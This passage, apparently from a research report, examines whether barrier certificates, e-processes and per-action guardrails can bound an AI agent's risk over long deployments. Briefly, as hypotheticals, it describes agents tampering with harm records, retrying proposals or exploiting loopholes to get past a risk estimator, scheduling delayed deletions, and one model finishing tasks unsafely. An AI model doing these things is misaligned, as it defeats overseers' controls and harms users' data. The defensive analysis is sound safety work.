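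Another approach is to split the run in two. In an example from *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics* (2020), a certificate with a time limit shows that the chance of failure up to time 6 is at most 0.1961. A separate argument shows that the chance of any later failure is at most 0.0005, so the chance of ever failing is at most 0.1966. This works only if the danger falls quickly over time.

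### From hand-made functions to neural networks

In the 1960s, Kushner extended a much older idea, the Lyapunov function, to random systems. A Lyapunov function is a quantity like energy that falls as a machine runs, and engineers use it to show that a machine without random disturbances is stable. They usually had to find such functions by hand. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004) made the search automatic for systems whose equations are polynomials. A computer can find both the certificate and the bound by convex optimisation, a kind of problem it can solve reliably.

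More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as the function B. Typically, one program trains the network on sample states, and another checks the conditions over the entire range of states and sends back any states that violate them for more training. The check is needed because a network can meet the conditions at a million sample points and still violate them in between. One common way to check is to divide the range of states into small cells and bound the network's output in each. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a system with two variables and 10^20 for one with ten.

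Polynomials also become unwieldy as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients with two variables, 1,001 with ten, and about 4.6 million with a hundred. The state of an AI agent includes its whole conversation and every file it can change, which takes far more than a hundred variables to describe.

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend what certificates can prove, but they do not remove this obstacle. *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2025) lets the function change over time, which gives sharper bounds for a finite period. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that, for a class of randomly disturbed systems, a polynomial certificate exists whenever the system meets its safety target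 over a finite period with some margin. It leaves scalable ways of finding one to future work.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, remove the need to know how likely each disturbance is. Their method assumes that the engineer knows the system's equations and the range of possible disturbances. It first looks for a *robust invariant set*, a group of safe states that no disturbance in that range can push the system out of. It then uses random samples of the disturbance to show that the system will probably reach this set within K steps without failing on the way. The probability of staying safe forever is then at least (1 − ε)^K, where ε limits the risk per step before the system reaches the set. The number of samples required is

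M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

where δ is the accepted chance that the samples mislead and m is the number of coefficients in the function that guides the second stage.

Suppose the system takes at most 20 steps to reach the robust invariant set and the function has 15 coefficients. To show with 99.9% confidence that the system has at least a 99% chance of staying safe forever, the method needs about 88,000 samples. That number is the same whether the system then runs for a day or a century, because a proof establishes the robust invariant set without any samples. A failure-free test would have to be about 690 times as long as the deployment to support the same claim for that deployment. Limiting the risk of failure before the system reaches the set can still take many samples, about 880 million for a limit of one in a million.

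### When no useful certificate can exist

The archive with room for only 20 copies cannot stay safe forever. However many copies it has, 20 bad days in a row would destroy them all, and the chance of that is (1/3)^20, or about one in 3.5 billion. Every block of 20 days carries at least that risk, so the chance of surviving them all shrinks to zero as the number of blocks grows.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, prove the general result that if the chance of surviving the next m steps is at most some ρ below 1 from every safe state, then the chance of surviving n steps is at most ρ^(n/m), with n/m rounded down. This bound falls to zero as n grows, so eventual failure is certain. It is also certain under the divergence condition of Shen and colleagues. In both cases, any certificate without a time limit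 must start at 1 or higher, because its starting value is never lower than the true chance of failure.

Eventual failure can still be very far off. Starting from 10 copies, the limited archive lasts about 6.3 million days on average, or 17,000 years. A company that needs the archive for ten years loses nothing by using a certificate that covers only a limited period.

Tkachev and Abate also show that a system can have a chance of staying safe forever only if its safe region contains an *absorbing set*, which the system never leaves once inside. This holds when the region is closed and bounded and the system's behaviour varies smoothly enough from state to state. Wu and colleagues prove that when every disturbance in a known, bounded range can occur, there must be a robust invariant set. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) shows that even a system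 that can choose its actions needs a set of this kind within the safe region, so a cleverer controller cannot avoid the requirement. The original archive could stay safe without one only because it had room for unlimited copies.

A system under constant noise often has no safe set of states that it is certain never to leave. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that one result without a time limit relies on the noise vanishing when the system reaches its resting point. A drone in gusts of unlimited strength has no such resting point, and it has no robust invariant set, which is a set of states it would stay in whatever the noise.

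### Open environments

Storage where no command can erase old versions is one such refuge for the file-tidying agent. A proof about this storage doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, but it covers only the loss of files stored there. If the agent can also send email, it could still send confidential records to a stranger.

A certificate for the whole agent would have to show that the danger score does not rise on average from any state. This requires probabilities for the next user message, the next web page, and the model's response to each, and nobody has reliable estimates of them. If some harmful input can arrive at any time, and the agent always has at least some fixed chance of acting on it, no proof can bound the risk over an unlimited deployment. But a control outside the model might block the harmful action every time, so an open environment does not by itself show that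 this minimum chance exists.

Controls of that kind also depend on assumptions. Shen and colleagues' defence checks proposed actions against stored safety constraints, but its guarantee holds only if the whole defence works as intended. If the language model that extracts the constraints misses one, the check cannot enforce it.

### A sound proof about the wrong world

Certificates differ in how sensitive they are to errors in the model. The table shows the chance of ever losing the unlimited archive, starting from 10 copies, if the company has underestimated how often it loses a copy.

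| True daily chance of losing a copy | Chance of ever losing the archive |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (as the proof assumes) | 0.1% |
| 35% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 13% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

An omitted event can matter more than an inaccurate probability. Suppose the model leaves out a one-in-a-million chance each day of a fire that destroys every copy. Including it lowers the chance of never losing the archive from 99.9% to zero. Tkachev and Abate show that if an event outside the model occurs with probability δ at each step, the chance of staying safe forever can fall from nearly 1 to 0, however small δ is.

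The same error has little effect over a limited period. If B never exceeds 1, such an event raises its expected value by at most δ per step, so the certificate still gives a bound of B(starting state) + δT over T steps. The fire adds less than 0.4 percentage points to that bound over ten years. In practice, unless the engineer can rule out every unmodelled event, the proof only bounds the chance of failure over a limited period.

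Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) propose checking a certificate while the system runs in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. In one of their examples, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 units forward with probability 3/4 or slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will arrive. If part of the route is a slope that makes slipping more likely, the proof no longer holds there. The robot never gets past the steepest point if it always slips there, but it still arrives if the slope is gentle, so a broken certificate does not show that the system will fail.

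Their monitor compares the observed changes in the score with those the certificate allows and raises an alarm when the mismatch is too large to be due to chance. It uses Ville's inequality to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A monitor on the archive could detect that copies were disappearing on 40% of days instead of 33%, and the company could add copies in time. It could not warn of the fire, which would not affect the number of copies until the day it destroyed them all.

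## What do anytime-valid statistical guarantees cover?

An *anytime-valid* guarantee holds at all times simultaneously, so a developer can check an agent's results after every step and stop at any moment. It limits the chance of ever drawing a wrong conclusion about the agent's failure rate, not the chance that the agent ever fails. An agent can be correctly certified to break a rule in fewer than 1% of steps and still be almost certain to break it within the next 1,000 steps. If a violation is irreparable, the first one comes too late to learn from, so a monitor has to rely on milder events.

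### Repeated tests compound too

A statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, or finding an effect that isn't there. According to *Study design*, five such tests on the growing data of one clinical trial have a 14.2% chance of producing at least one false positive. Five tests on separate data would have a 22.6% chance. The chance is lower for growing data because each test reuses the data from earlier tests, so their results tend to agree. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces figures that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 for larger numbers of tests.

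| Number of 5% tests | At least one false positive, same growing data | At least one false positive, separate data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

A false positive is certain in the long run because random fluctuations eventually carry the result past any fixed number of standard errors. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites his phrase and a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

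For an AI developer, the false positive to worry about is a false claim of safety. Suppose the file-tidying agent breaks a rule in exactly 1% of deletions, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Under the exact form of the rule of three, 299 deletions without a violation would be enough. If there is a violation, the developer extends the test to 473 deletions, which would be enough with only one violation. After further violations, the developer extends it again, to 628 deletions for two violations, 773 for three and 913 for four. Each test has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the agent, but the agent has about a 12% chance of passing at least one of the five.

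Bayesian methods, such as the conservative calculations for aircraft and cars, start from a prior belief instead. Ramdas and colleagues accept that planned, repeated checks do no harm if the prior states what the analyst really believed before seeing any data, but they warn that problems arise quickly when analysts choose a prior for convenience.

### Spending the error rate over time

One remedy is to make each test stricter, so that all of them together have a 5% chance of a false positive. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes two common versions for a trial with five planned looks at the data. Pocock's version requires a result of 2.41 standard errors at every look, instead of the usual 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's version starts at 4.56 and drops to 2.04 at the last look, so an early result must be extreme to stop the trial. More looks require stricter tests. With ten looks,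 each test needs a significance level of 1.07%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

Both versions assume a fixed schedule, which real trials do not always follow. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial had 3,837 patients and a monitoring board that planned seven looks at the data. The board stopped the trial after the sixth look, almost a year early, because the drug was reducing deaths. The board met on calendar dates, so the number of deaths between meetings varied, and the method would not have allowed extra meetings.

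Lan and DeMets responded with *error spending*. Before the trial, the researchers decide how much of the 5% they may have used by each point in the data collection. They can then look at the data whenever they like, as long as they know what fraction of it has been collected. The table shows the spending plans that correspond to the two versions above.

| Fraction of the data collected | Error rate spent, Pocock type | Error rate spent, O'Brien–Fleming type |
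|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

The arithmetic is like dividing up a lifetime risk budget, but this budget limits wrong conclusions, not harm. Researchers who time their looks at the data to exploit a trend can double the error rate in the worst case, although DeMets and Lan report that this has little effect under the most common spending plans. A bigger obstacle for AI is that researchers must know roughly how much data they will collect in total, and an agent with an open-ended job has no such total.

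### Betting against the claim that an agent is unsafe

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and it needs no preset schedule or end date. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the money of a gambler who starts with $1, cannot borrow, and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected money is at most $1 whenever the betting stops. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%. A developer who rejects the hypothesis once the evidence reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it wrongly, however many times they check.

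Suppose the developer wants to reject the hypothesis that the file-tidying agent has at least a 1% chance of a violation at every step, given the past. Each step multiplies the evidence by

1 − λ(x − 0.01),

where x is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step. The bet λ lies between 0 and 1/0.99, which keeps the evidence from becoming negative. If the chance of a violation is p, the average factor is 1 − λ(p − 0.01), which is never above 1 when p is at least 1%. The steps need not be independent.

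With the largest bet, each clean step multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, so the evidence reaches 19.985 after 298 clean steps and passes 20 on the 299th. An ordinary fixed-length test also needs 299 clean steps, so checking continuously requires no extra steps in a run without violations. However, a single violation permanently reduces the evidence to zero. Smaller bets need more clean steps to reach 20, but the evidence can recover after a violation.

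| Bet, relative to the largest | Effect of a clean step | Effect of a violation | Clean steps needed, no violations | Clean steps needed, one violation | Best if the true rate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | × 1.0101 | × 0 | 299 | Can't recover | 0% |
| Half | × 1.0051 | × 0.5 | 595 | 733 | 0.5% |
| A tenth | × 1.0010 | × 0.9 | 2,968 | 3,072 | 0.9% |

The best bet multiplies the evidence at each step by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome at the true rate divided by its probability at 1%. If the true rate is 0.5%, a violation is half as probable as it would be at 1%, so each violation halves the evidence. The evidence then takes about 1,940 steps on average to reach 20.

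The developer does not know the true rate beforehand, but can adjust the bet before each step based on earlier results. The developer can also split the starting dollar between several bets. With 50 cents on the full bet and 50 cents on the half-size one, the agent needs 352 clean steps instead of 299, but one violation no longer ends the test.

Not every running measure of evidence has this property. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) points out that a series of measures, each valid at its own moment, does not in general form an e-process. A running product forms one if each factor is valid given the past.

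*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school experiment with no real effect. False positives occurred in 37.6% of runs with 100 ordinary tests during the experiment, but in only about 2% with three e-processes. The e-process rate was below 5% partly because the simulation checked the evidence only after every ten pupils, so it missed some brief peaks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar contrast for simulated surveys, in which the anytime-valid test's false positive rate stayed below 5%.

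A *confidence sequence* uses such tests to keep a running range of the violation rates that the evidence has not yet ruled out. If the true rate is constant, there is at least a 95% chance that the range never excludes it. After n clean steps with the full bet, the top of the range is about 3/n, as in the rule of three, so continuous checking does not make rare failures easier to measure.

### Three different guarantees

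A developer who attaches "95%" to a safety claim could mean any of the following.

| What the guarantee is about | Example |
|---|---|
| The rate, at one chosen time | A single test after 10,000 steps has at most a 5% chance of wrongly showing a rate below 1% |
| The rate, at all times together | With checks after every step, the chance of ever wrongly showing a rate below 1% is at most 5% |
| Any failure | The chance that the agent ever breaks the rule is at most 5% |

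The 5% in both guarantees about the rate is the chance that the evidence misleads the developer, while in the guarantee about any failure it is the chance of harm.

Suppose the agent's true violation rate is a constant 0.5% per step. An e-process with the half-size bet will correctly show that the rate is below 1%, and this will remain true as long as the rate doesn't change. Yet the agent has a 99.3% chance of at least one violation in any 1,000 steps, and it will already have committed about ten by the time the average test ends. If each violation destroyed a customer's only copy of a file, those files would be lost even though the certificate was accurate.

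Limiting the chance of any failure to 5% doesn't limit the failure rate to 1% either. An agent that makes a single deletion, with a 3% chance of error, meets the first limit but not the second.

### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) uses e-processes to decide when a language model may act. In its example, a hospital retrains its medical assistant every week on its own cases. Under the contract, at most 5% of the answers the assistant releases may fail an automatic check, for instance by giving a wrong dose. This limit must hold at every moment on the hospital's own stream of questions, so meeting it on average over many hospitals or a long period is not enough.

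The method repeats these steps:

1. The model drafts an answer, and the system gives the answer a doubt score.
2. The system releases the answer if its score is at or below a cut-off, and otherwise withholds it.
3. An automatic checker marks the answer as a pass or a failure, even if the system withheld it.
4. For each of 15 possible cut-offs, the system updates an e-process against the hypothesis that answers within that cut-off fail too often.
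5. For the next question, the system uses the most permissive cut-off with enough evidence behind it. If no cut-off has enough, it releases nothing.

By the union bound, the 15 e-processes have to share one error allowance. If the allowance is 5% and half of it goes to these tests, each e-process has to reach 600 instead of 20. Khosravi and Huo cap the bet at half its largest size, so a single failure can at most halve the evidence. They also prove that the time needed to certify a cut-off grows with the inverse square of its safety margin, which is the gap between the true failure rate and the limit. Halving the margin makes certification take about four times as long, and they prove that no method can avoid this scaling.

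The guarantee is that, with high probability, the share of released answers that fail stays below the limit plus a margin at all times simultaneously. Cutting the margin to a tenth takes about 100 times as many released answers, so the guarantee offers little protection at the start. Even without the margin, a 5% limit allows 500 failures in 10,000 released answers.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The system must fix the model and scoring method before it receives each result. Answers with higher doubt scores must fail at least as often as answers with lower ones. A safe cut-off must stay safe, or change only slightly, until the tests restart. The guarantee covers only what the checker can recognise, and Khosravi and Huo leave checkers that make mistakes to future work. If a reliable checker can check answers before release, the hospital could block every failing answer,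 so the method is mainly useful when the check comes later.

In 480 simulated streams from eight tests in medicine, law, finance, science and mathematics, the share of failing answers never exceeded the limit. In the main comparison, which used limits of 5% to 25%, the system released 53% of answers on average, while five simpler methods exceeded the limit in every run. The system also stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in 100 runs based on models that kept training between rounds.

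The method was less useful when Khosravi and Huo rearranged the questions to make the failure rate shift. It again stayed within the limit in all 160 runs, but in 9 of the 16 arrangements it did so by releasing no answers. The paper's summary nevertheless states that the method released answers in every setting.

### Evidence that outlives a change

An agent can save time by reusing a stored solution, but the solution may become wrong when the facts change. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies how long agents keep relying on such outdated memories. Many systems keep a score for each memory, adding a point for every success and subtracting one for every failure. A memory with 1,000 points can fail hundreds of times before the system drops it. If its accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, it still gains three points for every one it loses, so the system may never drop it.

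The researchers tested this by asking questions about a database while editing its facts. Across five models, scores of this kind left about half of 156 outdated memories in use at the end. A detector that weighs each failure by how strongly it points to an outdated memory left 2% in use. An outdated memory produced an average of about 1,350 wrong answers with the scores and about 39 with the detector.

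In an e-process, a clean record can offset later violations in the same way. With the half-size bet, 10,000 clean steps raise the evidence against a 1% violation rate to about 10^22. If an update then raises the agent's true rate to 5%, the evidence takes about 1,600 more steps to fall below 20, and the agent commits about 80 violations in the meantime. The result is still mathematically valid, because the evidence is against the hypothesis that the rate was at least 1% at every step so far, which remains false after the update. But that hypothesis no longer describes the risk the developer faces.

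Zhou and colleagues therefore restart the test whenever the facts change. So that restarting doesn't renew the error allowance, they give the j-th test of each type of question a share equal to 6δ/(π²j²). The same shrinking shares can divide a risk budget over an endless run. Zhou and colleagues also warn against setting a separate limit for each new memory. If a system has a 5% chance of wrongly trusting each bad memory, it has a 95% chance of trusting at least one of the first 60 bad memories.

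When they set δ to 5% and scored only the memories' answers, their method never wrongly certified a memory in 5,779 periods in which it could have. But 10% to 11% of the answers from trusted memories were wrong. The limit δ controls which memories the system trusts, and a memory can be worth trusting on average even if it sometimes gives wrong answers.

Restarting depends on someone noticing the change. When the system received notice of every edit and discarded the affected memories, it gave no outdated answers. It gave 28 outdated answers per 10,000 questions when it received notice of half the edits, and 66 when it received none. A developer knows when it installs a new model, but may not know when a customer reorganises its folders or an outside service changes its output.

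Frequent changes can also leave too little time to rebuild the evidence. If 1,000 copies of the file-tidying agent each make 100 deletions a day, ruling out a violation rate of one in a million takes at least 30 days. If the model were updated monthly, the developer would finish the test just as the next model arrived.

### Failures that can happen only once

Monitoring provides little evidence about an irreparable failure before it happens. To rule out a hazard of r per step, the developer would need to observe 3/r steps without a failure, but if the hazard really is r, the agent has a 95% chance of failing during those steps. A monitor for excessive risk can raise an alarm after a single data loss, but that is too late to save the data.

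A developer can monitor near misses instead. Suppose one in every 10,000 deletions the agent attempts is of a file with no backup, and a control blocks all but one in 10,000 of these attempts. The agent then destroys such a file only once in 100 million attempted deletions, which is too rare to measure directly. But a fleet that attempts 100,000 deletions a day has about ten blocked attempts daily, so the developer would notice within days if that number doubled.

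The developer still has to show how the near misses relate to actual losses. If 1% of the attempts come from a corrupted list of backups that misleads both the agent and the control, the true loss rate is about one in a million, or 100 times higher. The monitor would record 1% fewer blocked attempts, which would look like a slight improvement. To find this kind of shared flaw, the developer would have to test the control separately, for example by deliberately corrupting the list in a copy of the system.

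Other proxies can be further removed from the harm. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use an e-process to decide when a model has reasoned long enough about a mathematics problem. One of their signals is how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same. The guarantee limits false alarms about this signal but does not cover whether the answer is correct, because a model that settles on a wrong answer produces the same evidence as one that settles on the right answer.

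Task completion can be just as misleading, because an agent can finish a task unsafely, as GPT-5.5 sometimes did in the long conversations that Shen and colleagues studied.

A medical trial shows the risk of trusting a proxy before testing its link to the harm. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial studied these drugs. DeMets and Lan report that the trial ended early, after less than 10% of the expected events had occurred, because the drugs were unexpectedly harmful.

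## Does checking every action against a risk limit keep a long run safe?

A *guardrail* is a check that blocks a proposed action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. A guardrail with the same limit at every step doesn't keep a long run safe, even if its estimates are perfect, because each action it allows may carry a risk just under the limit, and these risks add up. A developer can bound the total risk by choosing limits for each step that add up to a fixed budget. The guardrail then has to block more actions, and on a run of a million steps its estimates have to be accurate to a few parts in a billion.

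### Guaranteed safe AI and the gatekeeper

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For the file-tidying agent, the world model might describe the storage and its backups, and the specification might require that a copy of every customer record always exists.

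In the paper's formal definition, the specification gives a score between 0 and 1 to a whole policy, which is a rule for choosing an action after any history. The definition allows a specification to cover the next hour or the next ten years, so a guarantee of this kind can cover an entire deployment only if the specification does.

Doubt about the world model can still add up. If a proof covers n steps and the world model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and the proof covers a million steps, even a flawless proof supports only about 37% confidence that the policy will meet the specification.

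Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods are easier to verify, but if each period gets a new risk limit, the total risk allowed grows with every period.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such guarantees in its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that lets an autonomous AI system operate only within agreed specifications and checks mathematical proofs that the system will stay within them. The probability limit applies to trajectories, or whole courses of events, so at most a set percentage of trajectories from any plausible starting condition may be unsafe.

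The proofs would typically show that if one condition holds at time t₀, the probability of another condition at time t₁ is within a certain range. This also covers irreparable failures that happen before t₁, because lost data, for example, are still lost at t₁. But the plan calls for "finite-horizon safety guarantees", so the limit covers only a limited period of operation.

The programme has since dropped its planned machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary AI models were likely to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. *Safeguarded AI* sets out new director Ammann's May 2026 plan, which moves the £18 million meant for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme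 is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned funding call for physical systems.

Specifications in the new plan can still include an upper limit on the probability of harm. Unlike such a limit, a proof that a program never accepts a forged password, for example, leaves no risk per use to accumulate if its assumptions hold.

### The most cautious plausible theory

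Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, limit the risk of single actions when nobody knows which world model is right. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, while always following the most pessimistic member could let an absurd theory block everything. Their guardrail follows the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible enough:

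1. Give each theory a starting weight, its prior probability.
2. After each observation, multiply each theory's weight by the probability it gave to that observation, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
4. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action.
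5. Block the action if that probability exceeds the limit C.

Suppose the file-tidying agent proposes a deletion and there are four theories about the storage.

| Theory | Weight | Weight as a share of its own and all higher-ranked weights | Probability that the deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | 30% | 33% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 9% | 9.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
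| 4 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 2 |

With α at 5%, the guardrail drops the fourth theory and estimates the risk at 0.1%, but with α at 1%, it keeps all four and estimates 50%. A weighted average of all four gives 0.5%, so using the highest estimate among the remaining theories isn't always more cautious than averaging.

The paper's main theorem, Proposition 4.5, states how small α has to be. Let i* be the true theory and P(i*) its starting weight. Let Z be the observations up to time t, x the situation and proposed action, and H = 1 the event of harm. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times t and for every x,

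P(H = 1 | Z, x, true theory) ≤ the highest P(H = 1 | Z, x, theory i) among the theories kept at time t.

The proof uses Ville's inequality. One divided by the true theory's weight is a supermartingale, so the chance that the weight ever falls below δP(i*) is at most δ. If it never does, it stays above α. Because all the weights add up to 1, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory, and the highest estimate can't be lower than the true one.

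The theorem doesn't require independent observations, but it has other demanding conditions. The true theory must be on a list, finite or infinite, that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it must start with a positive weight. The guardrail must calculate the weights exactly. The developer must choose α without knowing P(i*), the true theory's starting weight. If that weight might be as low as one in a million and δ is 0.5%, α has to be below five in a billion.

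Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until the first tampering, the theory that harm has occurred and the theory that the record shows harm predict the same observations, so the guardrail will probably keep both if α is small enough. The guardrail can then block the first attempt if tampering is harm under the true theory.

### A bandit that explodes

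The theorem's guarantee covers the risk estimates at all times simultaneously, but it doesn't rule out failures. An action with a true risk of exactly C passes the check every time.

The researchers' own experiment shows the difference using a *bandit*, a simple decision problem named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a random reward. This one had ten arms, and an episode lasted up to 25 steps. Each arm's average reward depended on its known features and on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, which the agent had to infer from the rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the arms with the highest rewards were the most dangerous, as when profit conflicts with safety.

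The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail and limit. One guardrail, included for comparison, was given the true probability of harm. It allowed almost no explosions with small limits, but many with a limit of 10% per step. Since it made no estimation errors, those explosions happened because the limit was too loose. Bengio and colleagues note that if every action had a 10% chance of harm, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per step.

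The guardrail from Proposition 4.5 rejected few actions when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over all the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

The theorem applies only when α is at the low, cautious end of this range. The hidden list had 1,024 possible values, each with the same starting weight, so 95% confidence in the estimates requires α below about 0.005%. With a large α, the estimates were too low for most actions whose true risk was 50%.

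### Limits that add up to a budget

The experiment used a fixed limit, but the theorem also works with a limit Cₜ that changes from step to step. Suppose the limits over the whole run add up to at most Δ, as with the shares of a lifetime risk budget. A harmful run then falls into one of two groups:

1. At some step, the guardrail's estimate is lower than the true risk. By Proposition 4.5, the chance of this ever happening is at most δ.
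2. The estimates are high enough at every step up to the first harm. In that case, each allowed action has a true risk of at most Cₜ, so by the union bound the chance of harm is at most C₁ + C₂ + ⋯ ≤ Δ.

Adding the two gives

P(harm at any step) ≤ δ + Δ.

The table shows the bound for different limits, with δ at 0.5%.

| Limit per action | Actions | Bound on the chance of any harm |
|---|---|---|
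| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 100.5% (no information) |
| 1 in 200 million | 1 million | 1.0% |
| 1 in 200 million | 100 million | 50.5% |

The δ part doesn't grow with the length of the run, because the theorem covers all times at once, but it can grow with the number of copies. If 1,000 copies each learn separately, each has a 0.5% chance of misleading estimates, and the union bound gives no useful limit. If a single guardrail learns from all the copies' observations and checks all their actions, the bound includes δ only once.

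The developer can also subtract each action's estimated risk, instead of a fixed share, from the total risk limit and block any action whose estimate exceeds what is left. The same bound holds, and an agent that mostly takes very safe actions can run for longer.

### What the stricter limits cost

A smaller limit rules out useful actions as well as reckless ones. In the exploding bandit, rewards vary around each arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. An arm meets a 10% limit if its average is at least 1.3 below the explosion threshold, but it meets a 0.04% limit only if its average is at least 3.4 below. The stricter guardrail therefore restricts the agent to arms with low rewards. On a run with no fixed end, the limits have to keep shrinking, and the guardrail may eventually block every action, so that the bound still holds but the agent does no work.

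A long record of safe actions is needed before the guardrail permits more of them. Suppose deletions are harmless, but a rival theory with the same starting weight gives each one a 1 in 100 million chance of harm. Each safe deletion reduces the rival's weight relative to the truth by only one part in 100 million. With α at five in a billion, the guardrail needs about 1.9 billion safe deletions before it can drop the rival. If the guardrail's risk limit is 1 in 200 million, it blocks every deletion until then, so the agent can't build up the record of safe deletions it needs. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests on duplicated data or knowledge of how the storage software works.

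The bound also assumes exact calculations, which are possible only for small problems like the bandit. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and the probabilities of harm. If its estimates can be too low by up to e at each step, the bound over n steps becomes δ + Δ + ne. On a run of a million steps, errors of one in a million per step would add 1 to the bound, making it useless. By the rule of three, confirming that allowed actions carry a risk below 1 in 200 million would take about 600 million test actions without a failure.

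Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that risk estimates can converge to the exact probabilities with more computing power, without needing unlimited data, so safety could improve as computers do. But he also lists approximation errors as an open problem and warns that the agent proposing the actions might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

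Even an agent that isn't trying to cheat can find such loopholes by trying again after each rejection. If the estimator has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly passing each dangerous proposal, an agent that makes 10,000 such proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The agent may also have information that the guardrail lacks. If it tends to delete folders that a colleague described as obsolete, in a conversation not included in the guardrail's input, the true risk of those deletions may differ from the risk of deletions in general.

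### Harm that comes after the check

A guardrail can also check for harm over too short a period. Suppose the file-tidying agent switches off the backups on Monday and tries to delete a folder on Friday. A guardrail that checks only for immediate harm will allow the first action. It can still block the deletion if it takes the whole history into account, and the bound then holds because the check comes before the damage.

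Two systems from August 2026 use the history in this way. *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a running summary of the agent's past actions and scores both the immediate danger of the next action and the accumulated risk. It can allow an action, block it, or put it on hold when the evidence is unclear or the accumulated risk is high. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) works before the agent chooses an action. It combines signs of danger scattered through a conversation into a signal that steers the model, for example towards ending the task instead of running a harmful command. Remembering past evidence helps a system judge the next action, but it doesn't limit the total risk.

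History doesn't help if the damage requires no further action. If the agent schedules a script on Monday that will delete old folders on Sunday, the guardrail has no action to check on Sunday. When it checks the action on Monday, it therefore has to count all the harm the script could do. If it counts only harm within the next 24 hours, the sum of the limits leaves out the loss on Sunday. Counting later harm requires a world model that is accurate over the longer period.

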